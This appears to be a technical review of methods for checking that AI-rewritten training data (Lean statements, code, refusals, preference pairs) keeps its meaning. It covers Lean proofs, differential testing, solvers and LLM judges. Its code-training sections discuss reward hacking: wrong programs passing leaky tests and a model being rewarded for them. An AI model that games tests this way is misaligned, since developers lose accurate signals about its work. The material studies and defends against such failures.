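When asked for the shortest proof that Lean would accept, the model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. When allowed any technique, it did so for 45. The proofs were valid, but many of them showed only that both statements were true. In one case, the model introduced the assumed statement, never used it, and finished with a library theorem that already stated the goal.

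The second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, reads the proof terms of such proofs and rejects those that don't use the assumed statement properly. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. With the best prompt, which asked the model to turn one statement into the other, it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 104 pairs came up for review because ProofAudit had not accepted them in both directions, and a pair it wrongly accepted would probably have kept its "equivalent" label. The finding about the model's proofs is stronger, because people judged the paired statements to be different and a capable prover still proved implications in both directions for dozens of the pairs.

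A stronger solver improves compiler validation because it finds more cases of refinement, which is the relation engineers want. Provable equivalence is the wrong relation for rewritten problems, so a stronger prover finds more pairs that satisfy the wrong test. A developer who upgraded the prover could then mistake a higher acceptance rate for better rewrites. If the allowed steps are fixed in advance, a better prover can confirm more of the good rewrites without changing the standard for accepting one.

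Yu, Wu and colleagues make the same argument but use a different criterion. In their method, two statements are equivalent only if their assumptions are equivalent and their conclusions are equivalent. Their program, ACE, reports "equivalent" or "inequivalent" only when it has a proof, and otherwise reports "inconclusive". BEq+ accepted 94–96% of the pairs they built from unrelated true statements, and a language-model scorer accepted 42% of small edits that changed the meaning, while ACE accepted none of either kind.

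The two methods can disagree about quite ordinary rewrites:

- If n² is even, then n is even.
- If n is not even, then n² is not even.

SemantEq treats these two statements as differing only by a logical rearrangement, while ACE treats them as different because their assumptions don't match. Either verdict can be right for training data, depending on whether the rewrite has to preserve the problem's difficulty. The statements make the same claim about numbers, but the usual way to prove the first is to prove the second, so replacing the first with the second gives away the main idea if the exercise is to write a proof. The developer has to decide whether difficulty is on the protected list before choosing a validator.

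### Errors in the original

All these comparisons assume the reference is right. Poiroux and colleagues checked the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. If a reference leaves out a condition, a rewrite that leaves out the same condition will pass, and a correct rewrite may fail.

The same is true of stored answers. A validator that compared the circle problem from *DAPO* with a careful paraphrase would miss the error, because both would give the same wrong value for the smallest x, 11 − 2√6. RePro's method would catch it, because no prover can prove a false statement in Lean. But a proof of the answer doesn't show whether the new problem resembles the old one. A developer who needs a faithful rewrite with a correct answer has to check faithfulness and correctness separately.

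## How can rewritten code be shown to behave as before?

A coding task for reinforcement learning usually stores tests instead of a reference answer. The model writes a program, and a grader runs it on inputs with known outputs and rewards the model if the outputs match. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a program only if it passed every test within a time limit. If a rewrite breaks the task's code, or the tests miss a fault, training can reward programs that don't work.

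The damage may extend beyond programming. As Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a model that learns to cheat for its reward can become misaligned much more broadly, although an honest mistake that weak tests miss is not cheating.

Developers may rewrite the reference solution, the tests or the program that the model has to repair. Rewritten code is easier to check than a rewritten safety warning because a computer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

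### Two functions and an empty basket

In this invented example, a language model rewrites the reference solution to a task that involves computing the total price of a shopping basket in cents.

```python
# Original
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
    return result

# Rewrite
def total(prices):
    result = prices[0]
    for price in prices[1:]:
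        result = result + price
    return result
```

The original starts at zero and adds every price. The rewrite starts with the first price, `prices[0]`, and adds the others. The first three rows below are the tests that come with the task.

| Basket | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| [250] | 250 | 250 |
| [100, 300] | 400 | 400 |
| [500, 0, 250] | 750 | 750 |
| [] | 0 | Error |

The rewrite crashes on an empty basket because there is no first price. The functions agree on every other basket, so more tests like the first three would not reveal the difference.

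Random tests would help only if they include empty baskets. If a program picks each basket's length at random from 0 to 9, 50 tests have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one empty basket. If it picks from 1 to 10, the tests will never include one, no matter how many are run.

Whether the crash matters depends on the task description. If it specifies that every basket holds at least one item, the rewrite is what compiler engineers call a refinement, because the description doesn't specify a result for an empty basket. Otherwise, the rewrite is wrong, and the error can spread to new tests. A developer who used the rewritten function to compute their expected outputs would record a crash as the right result for an empty basket, and the grader would then reject correct programs.

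### The same tests before and after

Mahmud and colleagues used this kind of differential testing on much larger programs. They wrote 14 transformations for Python code, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement, renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They applied each one separately, wherever it fitted, in the open-source projects SymPy (algebra), sqlfluff (style checks for database queries) and xarray (tables of scientific data). The projects have about 43,000 tests in total, and every test had the same outcome under all 14 transformations.

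The result is strong, but Mahmud and colleagues call it evidence rather than proof, because the tests exercise only some of what the code can do. They also describe how a rewrite that looks safe can fail. One transformation replaces a `for` loop with calls to Python's built-in functions `iter` and `next`, which goes wrong if the project defines its own function called `next`. Some programs inspect their own variables while running, so even an unused variable can change what they do.

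Such cases are rare, but one rewritten project can contain thousands of changes. If a transformation were wrong at one place in 10,000, applying it at 5,000 places would have about a 39% chance of breaking something. The 14 transformations therefore skip any place where the code doesn't show that the change is safe.

The tasks in this study ask an AI agent to fix a bug, so the rewritten project must still contain the bug. Before using a rewritten version, Mahmud and colleagues checked that the tests for the bug still failed and that the tests for everything else still passed.

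A rewrite can preserve the code's behavior and still make a task harder. The agents' success rates were up to 6.7 percentage points lower in the rewritten projects, and the drop was statistically significant for 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and task collection. A developer who wants to preserve difficulty would have to measure it separately, since the tests can't detect changes in difficulty.

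*TraceViT* (2026) applied differential testing to a real training-data pipeline, in which programs generate puzzles on small colored grids. A language model rewrote those programs to also record the intermediate steps of each solution. The pipeline ran the old and new programs with hundreds of random seeds and required identical outputs. The rewritten programs also had to reproduce 1,000 published examples for each of 400 puzzle types, and all 400,000 matched. Rewrites that failed a check went back to the model for correction, so this figure describes the finished programs, not how often the model made mistakes.

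The pipeline also required the old and new programs to produce the same errors and reject the same inputs. A comparison that skipped crashes would have missed the difference between the two basket functions.

### Transformations that a language model invents

Mahmud and colleagues spent much of their effort working out when each transformation is safe. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) had a language model design the transformations instead. The model was given five programs at a time and had to propose a change that suited all five and differed from its earlier proposals. It then wrote several candidate programs to carry out each change.

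To choose between candidates, Hooda and colleagues ran them on 1,000 programs that came with unit tests, which are small tests of individual pieces of code. They scored a candidate transformation T by

R(T) = (1/n) × Σ A(x, T(x)) × L(x, T(x))

where the sum runs over the n programs x. A is 1 if the rewritten program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. L measures how different the two versions look to a clone detector, a model that predicts whether two programs do the same thing. The purpose was to produce difficult training examples for clone detectors, so a high score required a program that passed its tests and looked unlike the original.

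The method produced 20 new transformations. The most successful one changed 840 of the 1,000 programs so that they still passed their tests, and the least successful did this for only 11. The other programs were either unchanged or failed, so a developer would need to test each output, not just approve the transformation.

The scoring rule could also favor subtle errors. A candidate that changes behavior no test covers still gets A = 1, and its output may well look less like the original, which raises L. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates might therefore select one with errors the tests miss. Running tests that were not used in the selection would reduce this risk.

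### Rewrites that a solver has to accept

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), a language model's rewrites had to pass a formal check. The programs are written in a very small language with whole numbers, addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignments, "if" statements and "while" loops. It has no lists, so it can't express the basket example.

The process had four main steps:

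1. Gemini-3.8-Flash received a program and wrote ten versions that should behave identically. Each had to change the order in which the program makes decisions or repeats steps, and use at least two further techniques, such as reordering statements.
2. An ordinary program threw out versions that did not parse, had lost a required variable, or were the same program as the original. It also threw out versions that had altered the markers reserved for code to be inserted later.
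3. It ranked the remaining versions by how much they changed the program's structure. A solver, cvc5, then took them in that order and looked for starting values that would make any final value differ.
4. The first version that the solver validated entered the dataset. If a version failed, the model could repair it using the solver's feedback, and the solver checked it again.

This produced 100 pairs of programs, and the rewrites were substantial. One program's syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure) started with about 92 parts, and turning it into the other's took 53 edits on average.

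The solver covers every starting value within its limits, which no set of tests could do. But it uses fixed-size numbers, restricts the inputs to a range and unrolls each loop a limited number of times, much as Alive2 does for compilers. A rewrite that fails only on very large numbers could still pass.

The researchers then asked five language models to write equivalence proofs for these pairs and for a second version of each pair in a language where conditions work backwards. A checker accepted 56.4% of the 1,000 proofs at the first attempt and 79.7% after the models received feedback. The solver had already validated every pair, so these rates measure only the proofs. Many rejected proofs were malformed or misapplied a rule. Others relied on false claims, or on true claims that did not fit together.

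When the models could answer in ordinary prose, they correctly said that the two programs were equivalent 90.6% of the time. However, every pair was equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored 100%. In 377 cases, a model gave the right verdict but failed to produce an acceptable proof. In one explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 supported a correct verdict with the false claim that two variables always matched across the programs at the start of each pass through a loop. On the second pass, they could be 0 and 0 in one program but 5 and 0 in the other.

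### How well do models judge equivalence unaided?

A test set with only equivalent pairs can't show how often a model would approve a broken rewrite. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, included both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. They took pairs of programs from coding contests and made one to five small edits. Some edits were harmless, such as renaming a variable everywhere, and others broke the program, such as renaming it in only some places. The table shows how often three models correctly judged whether the programs were equivalent.

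| Model | Two identical programs, then a breaking edit | Two identical programs, then harmless edits | Two different correct solutions, then harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.1 was the best of the three at detecting broken copies, but it still missed 7% of them. It also rejected nearly half of the equivalent pairs that used different methods, so a developer who relied on it would lose many of the most varied rewrites. Some small open models were useless as validators. For example, DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, labelled every broken copy equivalent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on broken copies from 81.0% to 65.5%.

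Oza and colleagues confirmed their labels by running each contest problem's tests, so a few of the "equivalent" pairs may differ on inputs the tests don't cover. That could make the models look slightly worse than they are.

Newer models do much better on narrower questions. In the November 2026 experiments, the five models also judged individual claims from their own proofs and agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 99.98% of the time. But nearly all the claims were true, and the models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 that the solver refuted, even though the claims were about a tiny language whose rules were written out in the prompt. A recent model's verdict is useful for finding suspicious rewrites, but it is a poor substitute for running the code.

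### When the tests are wrong

Running rewritten code can show that it behaves as before only to the extent that the tests check its behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised collection of software-repair tasks, calls a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Many published tasks don't meet this standard.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for wrong solutions that pass a task's tests. In two public collections, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks had at least one. Better-maintained collections have the problem too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* put 731 tasks through three rounds of repair. In the last round, language models and people audited the tasks and flagged 200, of which engineers repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and discarded 89. The hackability audit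 then searched for wrong solutions to 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found one that passed for 23 of them. Language models alone decided which solutions were wrong, so the exact number is uncertain, but the repair process had clearly not removed the problem.

Tests can also reject correct programs, usually because they require a detail that the instructions never mention. A test for the basket task might require the error message "Invalid price" when the description asks only for an error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection. When a language model flagged a test as possibly too strict, models from two companies each wrote a solution that followed the instructions but differed from the stored solution in the flagged detail. The paper reports that the tests rejected a correct solution in 1,091 tasks, or 48%.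 Models from both companies agreed on 963 of these.

Adding the missing requirement to the instructions can fix this, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit without giving away the solution.

Tests can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones, and making them stricter fixes only the first problem. Researchers audited the tests in *CodeAssay* (2026), a collection of programming tasks, and then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them. 83 went from pass to fail, and 87 went from fail to pass, partly because the audit removed tests that no correct solution could satisfy.

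These errors do harm twice when a developer uses the same tests to check a rewrite and later to reward the model. In the basket example, the faulty reference solution would pass three tests that don't include an empty basket, and a model that made the same mistake would then be rewarded for passing them. A developer should therefore check the rewrite with additional inputs, even if the task keeps its original tests.

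### What do these errors do to training?

Chen and colleagues report that false acceptance and false rejection interfere with reinforcement learning by making the reward noisy. To reduce false rejection, they dropped problems with several valid outputs, because their grader could compare a program's output with only one reference output. To reduce false acceptance, they selected tests with tricky and extreme inputs. They also dropped any problem that a strong model failed in all eight attempts. After these and other filters, 8,520 problems remained.

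Thorough testing is slow. Even with 64 processes running at once, Chen and colleagues took about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers.

Earlier research found that models can tolerate random mistakes in up to 15% of rewards, since such mistakes tend to average out. Zhang points out that a weak test behaves differently, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. To measure the effect, Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python exercises, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a newer set (about 105 per exercise). Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis and the criterion for a meaningful difference before seeing the results.

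The weak tests overstated the model's performance during training by 8.37 points. But on new exercises, the model trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better than the one trained with the weak tests. The plausible range for that difference extended up to 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable gap. Results were similar for two other small models.

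Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that 48% of them were wrong. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become more common during training. The model apparently kept making some of them without learning to exploit the tests.

Zhang acknowledges that this is reassuring only for small models, short exercises and 400 training steps. A more capable model has more ways to find a gap in the tests, and longer training gives it more chances to do so.

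Better tests made a larger difference in an experiment on harder problems. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write faulty solutions to contest problems and kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. The model then wrote new tests that the reference solution would pass and at least one of the kept solutions would fail. The faulty basket rewrite passes all three existing tests, so this method would discard it rather than use it to write a test with an empty basket.

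They trained Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, with the original tests and with the improved ones. It scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, with the original tests and 67.8% with the improved ones. Giving a little credit for passing only some of the tests raised the score to 68.4%. The gain is modest. It is larger than the effect in the other study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute that to model size.

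Developers can at least find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. Exercises with more of these programs also tended to have more of them rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This check requires a second, stronger set of tests.

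## Can a language model tell whether a rewrite kept its meaning?

Developers check rewrites of open-ended text, such as refusals and safety warnings, by comparing the old and new versions, because they can't run such text on test inputs or prove it in Lean. They use a similarity score, a test of whether each version implies the other, a translation back into the original language, or a prompted judge. All of these methods make mistakes, often on small changes that matter a great deal, so developers also need human labels to calculate how many bad rewrites get through.

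### Similar wording, opposite advice

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give related texts similar lists. A program can compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. A validator can accept any rewrite whose similarity to the source is above a fixed threshold, and this check takes little enough compute to run on millions of records.

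Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a validator of this kind from a working agent system. It was supposed to flag any rewritten instruction whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest similarity was 0.83. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.96 against a version that began "Administer the study drug".

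Changes from "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect, and softening a refusal is a similar edit. If a rewriter turns "I won't help you get into your sister's email" into "I'd rather not help you get into your sister's email", most of the words stay the same, but a model trained on many such responses could learn that its refusals are negotiable.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends heavily on wording. Changing one word may reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. In Frias's texts, typical reversals had a word-level Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with their source, and full paraphrases had about 0.06, so a threshold that rejects the reversals will usually reject the paraphrases too. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data itself, the validator's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy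 on good and bad rewrites) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences about grant funding even raised their similarity, from 0.96 to 0.98.

Embeddings contain some of the missing information. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the source, the best two of nine embedding setups scored the paraphrase higher 79–90% of the time. But real rewrites vary in how many words they share with the source, and the best threshold varied with that number. With one of the stronger models, the validator did no better than guessing on new texts. Frias's test sets were small and came from a single project, so other data could give different rates.

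Similarity is also a poor independent check on a judge's verdicts. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewriting text without changing its meaning, found that cosine similarity correlated with the judge's approvals (0.57). It instead uses edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. If a rewriter barely changed the text, the judge's approval is weak evidence that the rewriter can preserve meaning.

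Checking a protected property separately can catch changes that a check on overall meaning misses. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences*, Llinas and Chrisochoides (2026) screened rewrites for sentiment as well as overall meaning, because a rewrite can turn good news about a company into bad news while staying broadly similar to the original sentence.

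### Does each version imply the other?

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another. Developers run it in both directions because each direction misses some changes. For example, "Replace the battery tonight, because the alarm can't detect gas without one" implies "Replace the battery tonight", so a test from source to rewrite would pass even though the rewrite dropped the reason. The reverse test would fail because the shorter sentence doesn't imply the longer one.

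This strictness causes false rejections when the rewrite is supposed to add something. A friendlier version of the alarm response might open with "That chirp is maddening", a claim that isn't in the original. The test would reject this version even if it kept all the advice.

A rewrite can also pass a test of whether the original and the new version imply each other, and still make the record useless. "She go to work by bus" and "She goes to work by bus" imply each other, but only the first has an error to fix in a grammar correction exercise.

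Frias tried an entailment model in place of the similarity score. On one set of texts, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one 83% of the time. On a separately written set, this fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Still, a developer who had tested the model only on the first set would have trusted it too much.

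### Translating back

A developer who can't read Finnish can check a Finnish translation by having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. This catches many errors, but a mistake in the second translation can cancel out one in the first.

A careless word-for-word German translation of "You must not take these tablets with alcohol" (an invented example) would use "müssen nicht", which looks like "must not" but means "don't have to". Patients reading the German would learn that taking the tablets with alcohol is optional. If the translation back into English is just as literal, it reproduces the original sentence exactly, and the record passes with a perfect score.

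A good translation can also fail the check because of a mistake in translating it back. Using a different system to translate back makes matching mistakes less likely. Even then, the result will rarely match the original word for word, so the developer still needs a similarity score, an entailment model or a judge to compare them.

### Judges that notice a change and approve it

A prompted judge is more flexible, because its instructions can list the properties to protect. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well four judges notice a change in the strength of a claim. Each of 80 English passages received one such change, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". The judges saw every altered passage in three conditions:

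- **Edit alone:** the rest of the passage stayed the same.
- **Reworded:** a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence.
- **Reworded, with checklist:** the passage was the same as in the reworded condition, but the prompt told the judge to check claims, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causation.

The judges should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how often they approved one.

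| Judge | Edit alone | Reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Qwen and GLM performed almost perfectly when the edit was the only change, but they missed many of the same edits inside reworded text, which is where a validator for training data has to find them. Every judge rejected every passage that directly contradicted the source, so a test with only obvious errors would have shown no problem.

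The judges sometimes identified the change but still approved the text. One edit replaced "often" with "always" in the claim that we often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the edit when it was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek described the edit as minor and approved the text. With the checklist, it rejected the same text because of that edit.

The checklist is clearly worth using, but the experiment can't show how many correct full paraphrases it would reject, because Kaliutau did not include any. One warning sign is that GLM, using the checklist, approved just 69 of 77 passages that differed from the source only in a heading. Rewording also introduced possible changes of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of 24 sampled passages. These extra changes gave the judges more reason to reject the passages, but they also mean that the rise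 in approvals may not come from rewording alone.

Developers often test their own judges much less thoroughly. Long and colleagues revised their judge's prompt and retested it on the same 40 pairs until it reached their 90% threshold, so the final score probably overstates the judge's accuracy. Even on new pairs, 36 correct verdicts out of 40 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 97%.

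An accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. If 36 of the 40 pairs were good rewrites, a judge that approved everything would score 90%. The finished judge approved between 96% and 100% of the rewrites in each of five datasets, which could mean the rewriter was excellent or the judge was lenient. A developer can tell which by measuring separately how many broken rewrites the judge catches and how many good ones it rejects.

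### People draw the line in different places

These measurements need human labels, and people don't always agree about whether a rewrite changed the meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked four language-technology researchers to check 282 rewritten scientific claims. Some rewrites were meant to sound more convincing or more cautious, and others added a single word, such as "approximately" before "46.6% of participants". The annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the original, ranging from 74.5% of those meant to sound convincing to 90.0% of those with one decorative word.

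The annotators' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to the lopsided labels, since two people who nearly always say "consistent" will often agree by chance. A measure designed for lopsided labels gave 0.71. The paper concludes that annotators agree changes are uncommon but disagree about which claims have changed.

If two annotators each flag 18.2% of the claims as changed and their kappa is 0.25, then by a rough calculation, when one flags a claim, the other flags it only about 39% of the time. By chance, they would agree on 0.818² + 0.182², or about 70%, of the claims. A kappa of 0.25 puts their actual agreement a quarter of the way from 70% to 100%, or at about 78%. To agree that often, both must flag the same 7% of claims, which is about 39% of the 18.2% that each flags.

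A judge tuned to match one annotator's labels would learn that person's threshold for what counts as a change in meaning, along with any real skill at spotting changes. Developers can reduce disagreement between annotators by setting the threshold in advance. For example, they might rule that adding "approximately" to an exact figure is always a change, even if some people would disagree.

### Is the better response still better?

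For a preference pair, the validator has to check a comparison between two responses, both of which can change. The clearest human evidence comes from translation. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated English preference pairs into 23 languages. They showed native speakers of three languages a sample of the pairs, with the responses in random order, and asked which response was better.

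Before any cleaning, the speakers picked the response originally labeled "chosen" 84.1% of the time in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After filtering and refinement, the figures rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%.

Some of that improvement came from changed labels rather than better translations. Most disagreements arose when an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these cases as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated labels to match what the test was meant to measure. The same people might have made the same choices in English, so we can't attribute all of the original gap of 13 to 20 points to translation. Having them label the English pairs too would have helped.

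Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, made a milder change by translating only the prompts into Chinese and back. They left the responses alone because rewriting them might damage the preference. A model trained with DPO on the original pairs then ranked the two responses under the old and new prompts. The ranking stayed the same in 94.1% of cases for summaries of Reddit posts and 97.2% for conversations.

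Those figures cover only the cases in which the model was reasonably confident, which were 71% of the summary pairs and 56% of the conversations. They leave out close calls, where a small change in the prompt is most likely to change the model's preference. Within the confident cases, the model's preference matched the human label only 83% of the time for summaries and 76% for conversations. The figures are decent evidence that back-translation rarely changes this model's preferences, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

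Reward models can be much less stable. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had reward models rank four responses to the same request in three different wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a widely used model with 8 billion parameters, gave the same ranking all three times in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, did so in only 16%. Both picked the better of two responses about 70% of the time.

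This is a strict test, because four responses have 24 possible orders and swapping two nearly equal ones counts as a failure. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the request, since Zhou and Li screened them by embedding similarity and checked only part of the data by hand. Even so, a developer who uses a reward model to check rewritten pairs should first run it on paraphrases that people have confirmed are accurate. If the model reverses its preference on 5% of those and 6% of the new pairs, most of the reversals are probably the model's mistakes.

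A rewrite can also keep every pair in order and change how strongly one response wins. Reward models and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and derives preferences from the differences between scores. Under this model, odds multiply:

odds(A beats B) = odds(A beats C) × odds(C beats B)

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which C beats B with probability 0.02. If A beats C with probability 0.9801, then A beats B with probability 0.50. If A beats C with probability 0.9999, then A beats B with probability 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) A shift of two percentage points in how often A beats C therefore greatly changes how often A beats B, even though A beats C almost every time in both cases. The result is theoretical, and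 Xu and Kankanhalli did not study rewrites, but it suggests that checking only which item in each pair is preferred could miss changes that affect the trained model.

### How many broken rewrites remain?

Suppose a rewriter produces 100,000 records and breaks 5% of them. A judge catches 90% of the broken rewrites and wrongly rejects 4% of the good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
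| Good rewrites | 91,200 | 3,800 | 95,000 |
| Broken rewrites | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The accepted set contains 500 broken records out of 91,700, or about 0.55%. In general, if b is the share of broken rewrites, m the share of those that the judge misses, and r the share of good ones that it rejects, then

share broken after judging = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

The judge cut the share of broken records to about a ninth of what it was, but nearly half of the records it rejected were good. If the rewriter had broken 20% of the records, 2.5% of those the same judge accepted would be broken. A developer therefore can't predict the final error rate from the judge's accuracy alone.

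The result also depends heavily on m. If the broken rewrites were all as subtle as Kaliutau's and the judge missed 78% of them, as DeepSeek did without the checklist, 4.1% of the accepted records would be broken, and using the judge would have helped very little.

### Retries and panels

Retries are riskiest for records that have no good rewrite, such as a long safety warning that has to fit into one sentence. If all five attempts are broken and the judge has an independent 10% chance of passing each one, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through.

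In practice, verdicts on the same record are correlated. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of error, it will probably miss it in all five versions, and if it can, it will probably reject all five. This makes retries less dangerous than the calculation that assumes independence suggests. But the same correlation greatly weakens a panel, where a developer asks several judges about one rewrite and accepts it only if they all approve.

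The table compares the two arrangements. Each judge misses 10% of broken rewrites on average.

| Correlation between verdicts | One judge, five broken attempts: at least one passes | Five judges, one broken rewrite: all approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The middle row assumes that some records are harder to judge than others, so the chance of a miss varies between records. It models this variation with a beta distribution, a common choice. The resulting correlation between misses is modest, but it makes the panel's false acceptances about 300 times as common as they would be without it.

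A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of responses. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For these ten judges, the answer is about 3.5. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on entailment questions and found that they were worth only two or so independent votes. Their majority vote was hardly better than the best single judge, and sometimes worse. Neither experiment involved checking rewrites, but there is little reason to expect judges to be more independent at that task.

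Retries are riskier if the rewriter sees the judge's objections. It may fix the error, or it may only reword it in a way the judge accepts. Suppose the chance that a broken version passes rises from 10% on the first attempt to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four. Then 85% of the records with no good rewrite will enter the dataset. The records that pass will also tend to share whatever errors the judge misses, so those errors are less likely to average out in training.

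### What 300 clean records show

People can check a random sample of the rewrites the judge accepted. Their mistakes are less likely to match the judge's, and they may notice kinds of damage that aren't on the checklist. They should see the original beside the rewrite but not the judge's verdict, which could influence them.

If a share p of the accepted records is broken, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no broken records is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is just under 5%. If the auditors find no broken records in the sample, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In a dataset of a million records, that still allows up to about 10,000 broken ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes a random sample of about 3,000 with no broken records.

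In the earlier example, 0.55% of the records the judge accepted were broken. An audit of 300 accepted records would find no broken ones about 19% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors notice every failure. If they notice 40% of failures, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%, or 25,000 records in a million. This is a serious concern for subtle changes, because the annotators of the scientific claims rarely flagged the same ones.

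Rare categories need their own samples. If conversations about self-harm make up 2% of the dataset, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If a check finds no failures in those six, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that category is below about 39%.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer can have people check the cases that are hard for the judge, as well as a random sample. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, introduced a method that lets a judge decide only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is chosen using human labels. The developer can send the remaining cases to a stronger judge and then to people.

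As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developer wants the judge to disagree with people on at most 5% of the cases it decides. People label 500 randomly chosen rewrites, called the calibration set. The developer then tries thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the developer uses a standard formula to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate from the observed disagreements, with 90% confidence.

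| Confidence threshold | Verdicts above it | Disagreements with people | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 5.9% |

A threshold of 0.9 meets the target. At 0.8, the observed rate is still below 5%, but the upper limit isn't, so the developer stops and keeps 0.9. Stopping at the first failure prevents a lucky result at a later threshold from undermining the guarantee. The judge will decide about 40% of future cases, and the other 60% need a better judge or a person.

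The human labels are essential because a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested letting GPT-4 decide every case in which its confidence was at least 85%, with a target of 85% agreement with people. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, GPT-4 never met the target on two of the four datasets, one of which consisted of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

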